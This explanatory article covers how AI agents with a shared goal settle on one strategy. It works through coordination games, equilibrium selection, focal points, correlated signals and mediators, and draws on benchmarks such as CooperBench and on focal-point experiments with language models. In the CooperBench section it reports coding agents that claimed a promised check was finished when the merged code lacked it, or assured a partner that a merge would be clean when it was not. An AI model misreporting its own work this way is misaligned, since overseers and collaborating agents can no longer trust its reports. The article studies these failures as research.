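# How AI agents with a shared goal can settle on one strategy: focal points, correlated signals and mediators

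## Why agents with one goal still have to agree on a strategy

A coordination problem arises when several decision-makers want the same result and could reach it in more than one way, but only if they all choose the same way. Drivers solve one by all keeping to the same side of the road. Game theorists have studied such problems since the mid-twentieth century. Software developers now face them too, because they increasingly split one job among several AI agents working at the same time.

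Suppose two coding agents must move a service from its old database to a new one, and either of two storage plans, X and Y, would work. Each agent rewrites half of the service and must choose a plan without seeing the other's choice. If both choose the same plan, the service runs and each agent receives 10. If they choose different plans, the halves don't fit together and each receives 0.

| | Agent B chooses X | Agent B chooses Y |
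|---|---|---|
| Agent A chooses X | 10 each | 0 each |
| Agent A chooses Y | 0 each | 10 each |

Both agents want the 10 and both know how to earn it. They can still end up with nothing.

Such failures occur in real code. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), a study of programmers who each delegate work to their own agent, gives the example of a lookup function that returns a list while the code calling it expects a dictionary (a set of labelled entries). Either format would have worked if both agents had used it. The two edits merge cleanly but don't work together. *CooperBench* (2026), a benchmark for teams of coding agents, records a failure that occurred even though the agents had exchanged messages. One agent added functions for registering filters. The other rewrote a class in the same region of the file and assured its partner that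 the merge would combine their changes cleanly. The merge reported no conflicts, but the result lacked the first agent's functions, and the program stopped with an import error.

Missing information does not seem to explain all of this. *The Specification Gap* (2026) tested that explanation by comparing a single agent that wrote a Python class with agents that split the work. The single agent had seen the constructor, the routine that sets up the class's data, and the split agents had not. The penalty for splitting the work persisted when the experimenters gave both split agents the same constructor. The evidence is narrow because the experiment used only two Claude models and prompts that deliberately pushed the agents toward particular structures. Still, it fits the storage example, where the agents know everything about both plans and only need to choose the same one.

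### The odds of matching by chance

Suppose each agent tosses its own fair coin to pick a plan. Two of the four equally likely combinations match, so the average payoff is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, half of what the agents would get if their plans always matched.

The same reasoning covers larger teams. Let n agents choose independently and evenly among m equally good plans. Whatever the first agent picks, each of the other n − 1 agents picks the same plan with probability 1/m, so the probability that all of them match is

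P(all match) = 1/m^(n−1).

Three agents with four plans match one time in 16. With only two plans, each added agent halves the chance of a match, so ten agents match one time in 512. In the version used in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026), two players who cannot communicate each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if the numbers agree. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs agree, which is the formula's 1/100. People often do much better, because they tend to settle on numbers such as 1, 50 or 100.

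Agents that favor one option can do better or worse than agents that toss coins, depending on whether they favor the same one. If both coding agents choose X nine times in ten, they match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and earn 8.2 on average. If one chooses X nine times in ten and the other chooses Y just as often, they match with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 and earn 1.8 on average, well below the 5 they would average by tossing coins.

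Language-model agents can have opposite habits of this sort. A language-model agent is a program that sends a prompt describing a situation to a language model (a neural network that has learned to produce text) and then acts on the model's reply. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, stress that such an agent is not trained on the task and works out the situation from the prompt alone. They distinguish text agents, which return one action at a time, from code agents, which write out a plan for all the players as a program.

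One of their test games, Cat & Dog, resembles the storage choice with a signal in place of a plan. The first agent sees an animal, and the second must guess which animal it is. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. The first agent can switch a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that its partner sees the animal directly. The light would be a perfect signal if both agents read it the same way, but nothing in the rules favours "on means cat" over "on means dog". Each reading is a possible convention, a pattern that agents follow because they expect others to follow it, though another would have worked as well.

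In one episode the first agent ran on Gemini 3 Pro and the second on GPT-5.2. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that there was no inherent reason to prefer either reading, then chose to have the light mean cat because "on" usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2 wrote that the "natural convention" was for the light to mean dog, and guessed dog. Removing the wall would have guaranteed the pair 5. Newer models are not reliably more careful. Hayler and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol removes the wall far less often than GPT-5.2 did, while Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove it more often when they reason for longer.

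### The terms, applied to the storage choice

A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for an agent. A strategy is a full plan of what one agent will do, given what it observes. In the basic storage example, a strategy is either X or Y. If each agent could first run a speed test, "X if the test passes, otherwise Y" would also be a strategy. In Cat & Dog, one strategy is "light on for a cat, off for a dog". According to Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009), the mathematician John von Neumann argued in 1928 that strategies in this sense reduce even a game with many moves to a single round in which everyone chooses at once. This is why a small table can represent a long migration job.

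In a common-payoff game every agent receives the same payoff from each combination of strategies. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Game Theory Course*, give the example of two players who do well if they choose the same side, left or right, and badly otherwise. They contrast such games with constant-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Common payoffs are natural for agents in one team or organisation, because the organisation's payoff can count as the payoff of each. *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games* notes that a common-payoff game always has a joint strategy that gives every agent at least as much as any other joint strategy would. Finding it may take a great deal of computation in a large game. The storage example requires none, but it has two best joint strategies, and the agents must settle on the same one.

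A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no agent gains by changing only its own strategy. Both agents choosing X is one, because either would fall from 10 to 0 by switching, and both choosing Y is another for the same reason. A mismatch is not an equilibrium, because either agent could gain 10 by switching. In a third equilibrium, each agent independently tosses a fair coin to choose. If agent B does this, agent A averages 5 from either X or Y, so A gains nothing by choosing one option instead of tossing a coin too, and the same holds for B. This equilibrium yields only half the payoff of the other two, so agents can be in equilibrium and still do poorly.

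Myerson gives the standard reason for caring about equilibria. If everyone shared a forecast of how a game would go, and the forecast was not a Nash equilibrium, at least one player would prefer to depart from it, which would make the forecast wrong. This argument leaves only one possible forecast in a game with a single equilibrium, but it leaves three in the storage game and gives no reason to choose one over the others. The problem of equilibrium selection is to determine which equilibrium the agents will play when there are several.

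To solve that problem, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a rule in 1988 for picking one equilibrium in every game from the payoffs alone. In the storage example, swapping the labels X and Y leaves the payoff table unchanged, so such a rule must treat the two plans alike. The only equilibrium that treats them alike is for each agent to toss a coin, which is worth 5. To reach 10, the agents need something other than the payoffs.

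Thomas Schelling, the economist whose book Myerson was reviewing, had another reply to Harsanyi's project. He argued that any theorist's selection rule would be self-enforcing once everybody accepted it. That seems right, and it shifts the question from which rule is best to which rule the agents share. Always taking the plan that comes first in the alphabet is a foolish way to choose a database, but it earns the agents the full 10 if both follow the rule and each expects the other to.

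Expectations of this kind rely on common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when every agent knows it, every agent knows that the others know it, and so on without end. Game theorists usually assume that the payoff table is common knowledge, but a choice of plan often is not. Suppose agent A writes "going with X" in a log and agent B reads the entry. B now knows A's intention, but A does not know that B has read it. If A worries that B is still working from an older default of Y, A may switch to Y to be safe. B can foresee that worry, so B can no longer count on A to choose X. The two agents may therefore choose different plans even though B read the entry.

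### Three variants of the example

Small changes to the example change what the agents need. In the first variant, plan X is better, so each agent receives 10 if both choose X and 8 if both choose Y. In the second, the agents receive the same payoff but disagree about which plan will work, perhaps because they have seen different test results. In the third, each agent individually loses a small amount under one plan, say 1 for agent A under X and 1 for agent B under Y. Both still badly want to match, but A would rather match on Y and B on X.

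Even in the variant where one plan is better for both agents, they can get stuck on the worse one. Economists have sometimes suggested that theory should never predict an equilibrium when another is better for everyone, but Myerson disagrees. He imagines two islands whose people play the same game in pairs every day. On one island everybody expects friendly behaviour and each player earns 50; on the other everybody expects aggression and each earns 20. If one person on the poorer island acts friendly alone, that person's earnings drop from 20 to 0. Similarly, if both storage agents expect Y, an agent that switches alone to the better plan goes from 8 to 0.

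Myerson concludes that only someone the players see as an authority or leader can shift such expectations. That is probably too strong for software, since a designer who controls both agents can quickly rewrite both sets of instructions. The claim is more plausible when the agents have different owners.

### Where the three remedies come from

The oldest remedy, the focal point, needs no extra mechanism. A focal point is an option that agents choose because it stands out and each expects the others to see that it does. For example, if every other service in the company already runs on X, then X stands out. The idea comes from Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In Myerson's summary, Schelling argued that anything in a game's surroundings or history that draws attention to one equilibrium can lead players to expect it and therefore to play it.

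A correlated signal is a random event outside the game that gives the agents something in common to act on. *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Aumann, 1974) introduced the idea, and game theorists derived the correlated equilibrium from it. A correlated equilibrium is roughly a lottery over joint plans in which each agent does best to follow its instructions if the others follow theirs. If the storage agents can both see one coin, and both choose X on heads and Y on tails, they match every time and earn 10. With two separate coins, they earned 5.

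A mediator is a party outside the game that hears the agents' reports, recommends actions, or acts for those who delegate to it. In *Multistage Games with Communication*, Myerson (1986) analysed a central mediator under the condition that no player expects to gain by manipulating reports or actions. Forges and Ray (2024), in a retrospective with the same title as Aumann's paper, *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, also point to work that Forges published in 1986. In *Strong mediated equilibrium*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009) later studied mediators that can play on behalf of the agents.

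It makes sense for a designer to work from the least demanding step to the most demanding. The first step is to diagnose the problem, because its variants call for different treatment. For example, a shared coin would make two agents with different forecasts match, but it would discard whatever either had learned. If the agents only need to match, an obvious option or a rule written into both sets of instructions may be enough, and neither adds a component that can break. A common signal or a mediator is worth adding when those simpler methods fail, or when the choice should reflect information or drawbacks known only to individual agents. If one is needed, the last step is to choose the software for the role, which might be a file lock, a vote or another language model, and to test it with the agents that will use it, including what they do when it stops responding.

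## Finding out what kind of disagreement the agents have

When one storage agent builds for X and the other for Y, the broken result does not show why they chose differently. Neither may have had a reason to prefer one plan, each may have doubted what the other would do, or they may have read the speed tests differently. A designer who can run the agents can often find out which by questioning each one before either starts work.

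The designer should first ask each agent what payoff it would receive from each combination of plans, counting any disadvantage that affects only that agent. Next, each agent should forecast how likely each plan is to work and give its evidence. Last, it should name the plan it intends to choose and estimate the probability that its partner will choose plan X. The designer should compare the two agents' answers in the same order, because a difference in payoffs or forecasts may explain a difference in the intended plans.

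Each agent should answer without seeing the other's replies. Models tend to copy each other, so two agents in a shared chat might agree only because the second followed the first. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models solve mazes together. When OpenAI's o3 wrote first to a copy of itself, it set out its whole map and a coordinate system. When the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote first and loosely suggested moving right, o3 copied that style and planned only the next few moves.

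It also helps to ask the agents several times and to swap the order in which the prompt lists the plans. An agent that always picks the first plan is choosing by position rather than preference, and it will pick a different plan from a similar agent whose list is in reverse order. A few trial runs can show whether the agents do what they said they would.

### The plans are equally good

In the simplest case, both agents report a payoff of 10 if they choose the same plan and 0 if they don't, and their forecasts agree, so they only need a way to break the tie. If agent A thinks B will choose plan X with probability p, A's expected payoff is 10p from X and 10(1 − p) from plan Y, so A should choose X whenever p is above one half. More research into the plans wouldn't help, since neither is better.

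The agents' predictions of each other's choices show whether they need a tie-breaking rule and how explicit it must be. If both expect X and intend to choose it, they already have an obvious choice and need no rule. If each thinks the other is about equally likely to choose X or Y, almost any rule will do. If A confidently expects X while B confidently expects Y, they are following different conventions, and a shared rule must be explicit enough to override both.

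Agents should treat near-ties the same way. If the tables show 10 for one plan and 9.9 for the other, a long discussion could easily lose them more than the 0.1 they would gain from the better plan.

### Both agents prefer X but doubt each other

Now suppose that the agents receive 10 each if both choose X, 7 each if both choose Y, and 0 if they differ. Both agents rank X first, but either may still choose Y if it expects the other to do so. With p again standing for the probability that B chooses X, agent A's average payoffs are

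X: 10 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 10p

Y: 0 × p + 7 × (1 − p) = 7 − 7p.

X is the better choice when 10p > 7 − 7p, or p > 7/17. Agent A should therefore choose X, the better plan, only if it thinks B is more than about 41% likely to choose it too.

Since 41% is less than half, an agent with no idea what its partner will do should choose X, which averages 5, compared with 3.5 for Y. Doubt is harmful when an agent has a specific reason to expect Y, such as an old configuration file that names it.

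The threshold rises if an agent that builds for X while its partner builds for Y loses 10 because it has to undo its work. Choosing X then averages 10p − 10(1 − p), which beats the 7 − 7p from choosing Y only if p is above 17/27, or about 63%. An agent with no idea what its partner will do should now choose Y, even though both agents still agree that X is better.

Agents that already rank the plans the same way need assurance about each other, and more evidence about the plans won't help them. If B intends to choose X but A puts the chance of that at 30%, the designer can put the same instruction to use X in both prompts and tell each agent that the other has it. The designer can also make the first steps easy to undo, which lowers the threshold for choosing X. Without the questionnaire, this problem is easy to miss, because if both agents doubt each other, they both choose Y and the service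 still runs, even though they earn 7 instead of 10.

### The agents forecast different results

Agents with the same payoffs may also disagree about the facts. Suppose agent A gives X an 80% chance of being the faster plan and agent B gives it 20%. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Robert Aumann proved that two agents' estimates must be equal if the agents share a prior, update it by Bayes's theorem, and have common knowledge of each other's current estimates. Sharing a prior means that they assigned the same probabilities before seeing any evidence. The result holds even if they have seen different evidence.

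To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that A's estimate is 80% and B's is 20%. A's evidence sorts the situations consistent with this common knowledge into groups, and A's estimate must be 80% in every group, because otherwise it would not be common knowledge. Averaging over the groups gives the event a probability of 80% across all the situations. B's evidence sorts the same situations differently, but the same argument gives 20%. A single prior cannot give the event two probabilities across the same situations, so estimates that are common knowledge cannot differ.

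Suppose agents A and B both start with a 50% estimate that plan X is faster than plan Y. Each runs its own speed test, which picks out the faster plan 80% of the time. A's test favours X and B's favours Y, so A's estimate rises to 80% and B's falls to 20%. If each agent knows how the other formed its estimate, it can work out the other's test result from the estimate alone. The two results cancel out, so both agents return to 50% and need only a tie-break.

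If the agents stay at 80% and 20% after telling each other their estimates, at least one of the theorem's conditions has failed. The designer can narrow down the cause by giving both agents all the test logs and asking each privately for a new estimate. If the gap closes, the agents had unshared evidence, and the remedy is to share it. If the gap remains, they probably have different priors, such as different views on how far to trust a speed test. A reasoning error is also possible, since language models do not reliably follow Bayes's theorem.

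The second round of questions should be private too, because an agent may give way in conversation without having learned anything. Davidson and colleagues found tentative signs of this in the maze task. Pairs in which a weaker model wrote first had about 30% lower odds of any disagreement than pairs in which a medium-strength model wrote first. The weaker models were not better at mazes, so the lower odds are more likely to reflect compliance than shared understanding.

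If the priors do differ, someone has to decide which one the agents will use. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, a blog post on AI agents built by different developers, calls this the prior-selection problem. People who analyse games with private information usually assume that all players share a prior about what the others know, but separately built agents have no particular reason to share one. Many priors may be reasonable, especially when an agent's "beliefs" are a complicated property of a neural network.

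In the post's example, the agents have different goals, and one threatens the other. The target does not know whether the threatener is committed to carrying out the threat. Suppose the target would lose 5 by giving in and 10 if the threat were carried out. It should then give in only if it thinks the chance of commitment is above 50%. If the target puts that chance at 30% but the threatener believes the target puts it at 70%, a committed threatener will make the threat, the target will refuse, and both will end up with their worst outcome. If they had shared a prior and both known it, the threatener would have foreseen the refusal and made no threat.

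As a remedy, the post proposes that the developers agree in advance on a measure of how well a probability fits the data both agents have observed, and that both agents then use the probability that fits best. Averaging the agents' own estimates would be simpler, but the target in the example would gain by understating its estimate. Agents with a common payoff have no such reason to misreport, so a mediator can combine their forecasts.

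A commenter on the post objected that developers who can coordinate this closely could deploy one agent or set both agents' priors themselves, so the problem arises only when agents don't know who their partner is. That seems right for a single team, whose designer can write the same starting assumptions into both prompts. The objection is less reassuring when the agents belong to different companies that have never discussed the problem.

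### One agent has a cost that the other does not share

The payoff tables may also show that the agents only nearly share a goal, which is often harmless. In the earlier variant, where A loses 1 under plan X and B loses 1 under plan Y, both matches are still equilibria and either gives both agents far more than 0, so the agents only need a fair way to choose between them.

Small private interests can do much more damage in a different game. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two agents that each provide half of a service. Each agent chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its half, and the service is only as good as the worse half. The users care only about the quality of the service. Each agent's payoff is the service's quality plus a private bonus, which is 4 if its half is the worse one and 2 if the halves are equally good.

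If both agents choose 7, each receives 7 + 2 = 9. If one agent alone drops to 6, the service falls to 6, but that agent collects the whole bonus and receives 6 + 4 = 10. An agent can gain by undercutting the other in the same way at every level above zero.

| Quality that both agents choose | Payoff to each | Payoff to an agent that alone drops one level |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | 10 |
| 6 | 8 | 9 |
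| 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 | no lower level |

If one agent chooses any quality above zero, the other does best by choosing one level lower. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0. The service is then worthless and each agent receives 2, although both could have received 9. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that common learning algorithms would also lead the agents to this equilibrium if each learned only from its own payoff.

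Conitzer and Oesterheld note that adding more quality levels can bring the agents' alignment as close to perfect as one likes. A bonus of 4 may seem too large on a scale of 7 for the agents to count as nearly aligned, but with levels from 0 to 700 it is tiny beside the value of a good service. Undercutting still pays at every level, so the only equilibrium is still 0.

Whether undercutting benefits an agent depends on how the bonus, b, compares with the smallest possible drop in quality, s. An agent that undercuts by one level gains the other half of the bonus, b/2, but loses s, so it benefits only if b is greater than 2s. If b and s are both 1, two agents at quality 7 receive 7.5 each, and an agent that undercuts receives 7, so the good outcome is stable.

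The designer has to change the payoffs or the options before a focal point or a shared coin can help, because in the original game an agent told to choose 7 would still gain by choosing 6. For example, two coding agents might each test half of a program while under instructions to save their own computing budget. Giving them a common budget would remove the private bonus. Or the designer could accept only work at quality 7 and count anything less as 0. An agent's payoff would then fall from 9 to 4 if it undercut a partner at 7. Both choosing 0 would remain an equilibrium, but both choosing 7 would be one too, so the agents would face an ordinary coordination problem with a better and a worse solution.

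### The agents agreed on a plan and still failed

Sometimes the agents' payoffs, forecasts and intended plans all match, but the joint work still fails. The designer can test whether the task is too hard by giving the whole job to one agent. If that agent succeeds, the failure came from dividing the work, and the designer needs to find out what went wrong after the agents chose a plan.

*CooperBench* makes this comparison on 652 tasks, which researchers at Stanford and SAP Labs built from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. Each task has two features that are compatible but often require changes to the same code. In the paired condition, each agent saw only its own feature and worked on a separate copy of the code. The agents could message each other at any time, and each message appeared in the recipient's next prompt. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes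 and ran the tests for both features. In the solo condition, one agent implemented both features.

| Model | Tasks solved by one agent | Tasks solved by two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 | 183 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 | 168 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 | 91 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 | 87 |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 | 30 |

All five models did worse in pairs than alone. Averaged over the models and adjusted for task difficulty, performance fell by 41%. The paper's summary gives an average loss of 30%, so the size of the loss depends on the measure. In a small trial on 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 30% with four.

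Splitting the work does not have to lower the success rate this much. According to the later conference version of *CooperBench*, pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three in ten. Even where each agent could implement its own feature alone, pairs of the best models failed about half the time.

In *CooperBench*, letting agents talk to each other made almost no difference to their success. Messages did reduce conflicting edits, because agents told each other which lines they would change. The agents were worse at agreeing on what the code should do. In one task, two agents exchanged ten messages totalling over 3,000 words about extending the same function. They agreed on line ranges but never confirmed the default value of a new setting, and the task failed.

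The researchers read through 50 failed runs to find the causes, which they sorted into three kinds:

- **Expectation (42%).** One agent clearly described its work, but the other carried on as if that work would not exist. In one run, an agent knew that its partner was adding a list of global filters at a stated place and still wrote code that ignored it.
- **Commitment (32%).** An agent did not do what it had promised. One agent promised a check at particular lines and later reported it finished, but the merged code did not contain it.
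- **Communication (26%).** The agents never exchanged what they needed for a joint decision. One asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and received no answer.

Only the communication failures, 13 of the 50, look like failures to settle on a plan. In the other 37, at least one agent had stated a plan, but one of the two then did not act on it. This suggests that a better way of choosing a strategy would have prevented only a minority of these failures, though the sample is small and sorting the failures took judgement.

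Davidson and colleagues tested the same gap with a much simpler task, solving a maze. They gave each of two agents a map of a six-by-six maze with about half the squares hidden, so that the two maps together showed everything. The agents could talk in whatever words they liked, but had to agree on every move. They scored 1 if they reached the goal, and less the farther away they stopped. To separate skill at mazes from skill at working together, the researchers also gave single agents either the full map or both partial maps.

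About half of the 32 models solved the full map almost perfectly alone, but nearly all did worse when working with a copy of themselves. Pairs of GPT-5 scored 0.99 and pairs of o3 scored 0.88, while pairs of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 scored 0.55, 0.48 and 0.41. In one run, a Grok 3 agent gave positions as row then column, and its copy read them as column then row. When the copy reported a wall, the first agent placed it on the wrong square and gave up a move that was open.

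Scores also depended on which agent spoke first. GPT-4.1 mini and o3 scored 0.77 together when o3 wrote first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. A single opening message from o3 also substantially raised the scores of two weaker agents that then finished the maze without o3. Bringing o3 in later helped less. A designer with one strong model and several cheap ones might therefore have the strong one open the conversation.

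GPT-5's near-perfect score shows that the gap can close on an easy task, but it has not closed on harder ones. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, when the two halves of a paired task had to share an interface, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 86% of tasks alone, but two agents working at the same time solved 57%. When the two requests called for conflicting changes to the same code, success fell from 62% with one agent to 16% with two. These agents did not know about each other, but telling them about each other did not help significantly, and letting them exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss. Agents usually wrote about the right topics, but then read messages too late or agreed to a design and did not follow it.

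More detailed instructions may not be enough either. In *The Specification Gap*, splitting a class between two agents lowered scores by 25 to 39 percentage points at every level of instruction detail tested.

Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports the *CooperBench* team's view that better prompts would not solve the problem and that models need training in how to collaborate. Most designers cannot retrain a model, but they can make promises easier to check. An agent can paste the exact code it has written into its message, and a program can merge and test the two halves before either agent reports that it is done. In *AECP* (2026), a proposed protocol for coding agents, the software around the agents records their commitments and compares them with the code each agent produces. This should help most with broken promises, which an agent working on a separate copy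 of the code cannot detect for itself.

Another option is to give the agents less to coordinate. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) treats this as a scheduling problem. A planner assigns separate parts of the code to agents working at the same time, and it merges a change to a shared interface before the work that relies on it. This requires someone to know in advance which parts each job will touch. If nobody knows this, the agents can take turns, each starting from the other's finished code. Agents that took turns in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* succeeded about half the time, still less often than a single agent. With many agents, the waiting would soon become impractical.

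## Letting the agents converge on an obvious choice

When two plans are equally good, the simplest approach is to add no coordination mechanism and see whether the agents choose the same plan anyway. They may if one plan is a focal point, perhaps because it uses the same technology as every other service in the company.

When plans have the same payoffs, one has to stand out by its name, by precedent or by its surroundings. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, a review of this research, calls such an option a label-based focal point. Labels also make it easier to test whether players are trying to coordinate, because a player may choose a large or an equal payoff simply because they like it, but few people care about a label for its own sake. If new labels change what people choose while the payoffs stay the same, the players were probably using the labels to coordinate.

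In 2000, Sarit Kraus and colleagues listed four features that make an option stand out, and Aharon and colleagues use that list. An option may be the only one with some property, the only one without it, the middle of a range, or an extreme. If five servers are numbered 1 to 5 and only server 4 is in Asia, then server 4 stands out by location, server 3 as the middle, and servers 1 and 5 as the extremes. Because every server stands out in some way, two agents could each pick an "obvious" one and still choose differently.

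Some focal points still work when the agents see the options differently. If one agent reads the server list from 1 to 5 and the other reads it from 5 to 1, they disagree about which server comes first but agree that server 3 is in the middle. A list of four has no middle, and neither does a choice between X and Y, so in those cases the agents need another feature that both notice and both rank highest.

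### Two accounts of how people do it

In level-k reasoning, a level-0 player chooses whatever comes to mind first, without thinking further. A level-1 player guesses that choice and matches it, a level-2 player matches the level-1 player, and so on. Cognitive hierarchy theory is similar, but each player expects a mixture of partners who reason fewer steps than they do. In both models, the level-0 choice carries through to the higher levels.

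In team reasoning, each player asks which rule would serve both players best if both followed it, and then follows that rule. The rule may lead to an option that neither player would otherwise be inclined to choose.

Level-k reasoning and team reasoning can give different answers. Suppose two players each name one item from the list champagne, chocolate, money, nothing and a trophy, and both win $10 if they name the same item. Someone choosing without thinking would probably say money, so level-k players settle on money. A team reasoner might choose "nothing" because it is the only item that isn't a reward. Two players who reason the same way would then win, but a level-k player paired with such a team reasoner would lose.

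Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, tested these accounts on about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, using 14 multiple-choice questions in each city. The study asked people to answer under three instructions: "pick" an answer, "guess" what a randomly paired partner had chosen, and "coordinate", where both partners tried to match. If people use level-k reasoning, their "coordinate" answers should look much like their "guess" answers. If they use team reasoning, their "coordinate" answers can gather on an option that few people would pick or guess.

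To score such answers, researchers use the coordination index, which is the probability that two people drawn at random from the group chose the same option. If n people answer and m₁ of them choose the first option, m₂ the second and so on, then

CI = [m₁(m₁ − 1) + m₂(m₂ − 1) + …] / [n(n − 1)].

Suppose ten agents split 6, 3 and 1 over three options. The numerator is 6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 36 and the denominator is 10 × 9 = 90. The index is therefore 0.4, which means that two agents picked at random have a 40% chance of having chosen the same option.

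An index of 0.4 is poor with two options but good with twenty, so researchers often multiply the index by the number of options. On this scale, random choice scores about 1 and perfect agreement scores a value equal to the number of options. With three options, the ten agents score 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, only a little better than chance.

People in Amsterdam scored 1.12 under "pick", 1.27 under "guess" and 1.85 under "coordinate", while people in Nottingham scored 1.20, 1.98 and 2.18. In Nottingham, most of the improvement came as soon as people thought about a partner's choice, as level-k reasoning would predict. In Amsterdam, most of it came only when both partners were trying to match, which looks more like team reasoning. This fits the overall results of Bardsley and colleagues, who found strong support for team reasoning in one experiment and support for cognitive hierarchy theory in the other.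 They concluded that the way people reason depends on the setting.

A simpler explanation may be that each player treats the partner's choice as random and makes the best reply to it. *Focal Points Revisited* (2017) compared this idea with team reasoning. It could explain why people choose an option with a higher payoff, as the uninformed agent in the last section did when it chose X for an average of 5 over Y for 3.5. But when all matches have the same payoff, every option is an equally good reply to a random partner, so the idea can't explain how anyone breaks the tie.

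### Small payoff differences can undo a focal point

Labels work well as focal points when every match pays the same. *Focal Points and Payoff Information* lists several experiments in which label-based focal points proved very effective in such games, including those that Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden published in 1994.

That last condition matters a great deal. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich tried the same kind of game with slightly unequal payoffs. In their Chicago Skyscrapers game, participants were asked to imagine a University of Chicago student as their partner, with each of them choosing which of two buildings to go to. Players often coordinated on the famous building when both earned the same from a match, but the paper reports that when the payoffs differed even minutely, the labels lost much of their effect and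 "miscoordination abounds".

Level-k reasoning offers one explanation. In the variant of the storage example where agent A loses 1 under plan X and agent B loses 1 under plan Y, A earns 9 if they match on X and 10 if they match on Y, and B earns the reverse. Suppose a level-0 agent chooses the plan that gives it the higher payoff.

| Steps of reasoning | Agent A chooses | Agent B chooses |
|---|---|---|
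| 0 | Y, its own favourite | X, its own favourite |
| 1 | X, expecting B to choose X | Y, expecting A to choose Y |
| 2 | Y, expecting B to choose Y | X, expecting A to choose X |

Two agents match only if one reasons an odd number of steps further than the other, so agents that reason equally far never match. If the payoffs had been equal, neither agent would have had a favourite. A level-0 agent would then have followed the label, and so would agents at every higher level.

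Crawford and colleagues found that the failures varied in complicated ways with the size of the payoff difference, which they thought suggested some level-k explanation. Higher stakes don't seem to help. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that in games with unequal payoffs, coordination did not vary with the size of the stakes and stayed close to what both level-k reasoning and the mixed equilibrium predict. In the mixed equilibrium of the storage variant, A chooses X with probability 9/19 and B chooses X with probability 10/19, so they match just under half the time, no more often than if they tossed coins, even though the company has many services running on X.

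The participants were people, and a language model may be less influenced than a person by the prospect of earning slightly less than the others. Designers still have good reason to remove small disadvantages to individual agents before relying on an obvious choice. For example, an agent told to minimise its own token use may favour the plan that requires it to write less.

### What language models find obvious

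Aharon and colleagues gave the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions to more than 20 language models. Their main analysis covers three Llama models from Meta, two Qwen models from Alibaba, and OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B. These seven came out between April 2024 and August 2025, so they are well behind today's best models. An appendix adds GPT 5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered every question 90 times, 30 for each of three shuffled orders of the options. The original experiment paired people with each other, whereas Aharon and colleagues told each model in the prompt that its partner was another language model.

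The table shows normalised scores for the Llama and Qwen models, pooled within each family, alongside human scores. The "culture" columns come from a changed prompt.

| City and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen | Llama, "culture" | Qwen, "culture" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 2.34 | 2.98 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.00 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.59 | 2.80 |
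| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 | 2.48 | 2.47 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 | 2.47 | 2.58 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

With the ordinary prompt, the models' largest lead over people is under "pick", where nobody is trying to match. People's tastes differ, while repeated runs of similar models tend to give similar answers. People improve sharply when they know they have to match, by 0.98 in Nottingham and 0.73 in Amsterdam. The Llama models improve by only 0.29 and 0.22, and the Qwen models by 0.15 in each city. Most of the models' agreement therefore seems to come from this similarity, and rather little from reasoning about a partner.

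Habit helps less when the partner comes from another developer. Aharon and colleagues report that all seven models, pooled together, remain competitive with people in Amsterdam but fall clearly behind in Nottingham under "guess" and "coordinate". Restricting the pool to one family raises the scores substantially. They write that people still lead in Nottingham even then, but their table shows the Llama family scoring 2.50 and people 2.18.

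The failures on single questions are more informative than the averages. Asked to coordinate on one of the five prizes in the earlier example, people in Nottingham overwhelmingly chose money and scored 4.33, so 87% of pairs matched. The models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71, or 54% of pairs. They scored slightly higher, 2.80, when the prompt asked them only to pick a prize.

Another question offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People tended to choose 2000, which starts a new millennium and is the only year outside the consecutive run. Many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number on the list, which works as a focal point if the partner also checks for primes.

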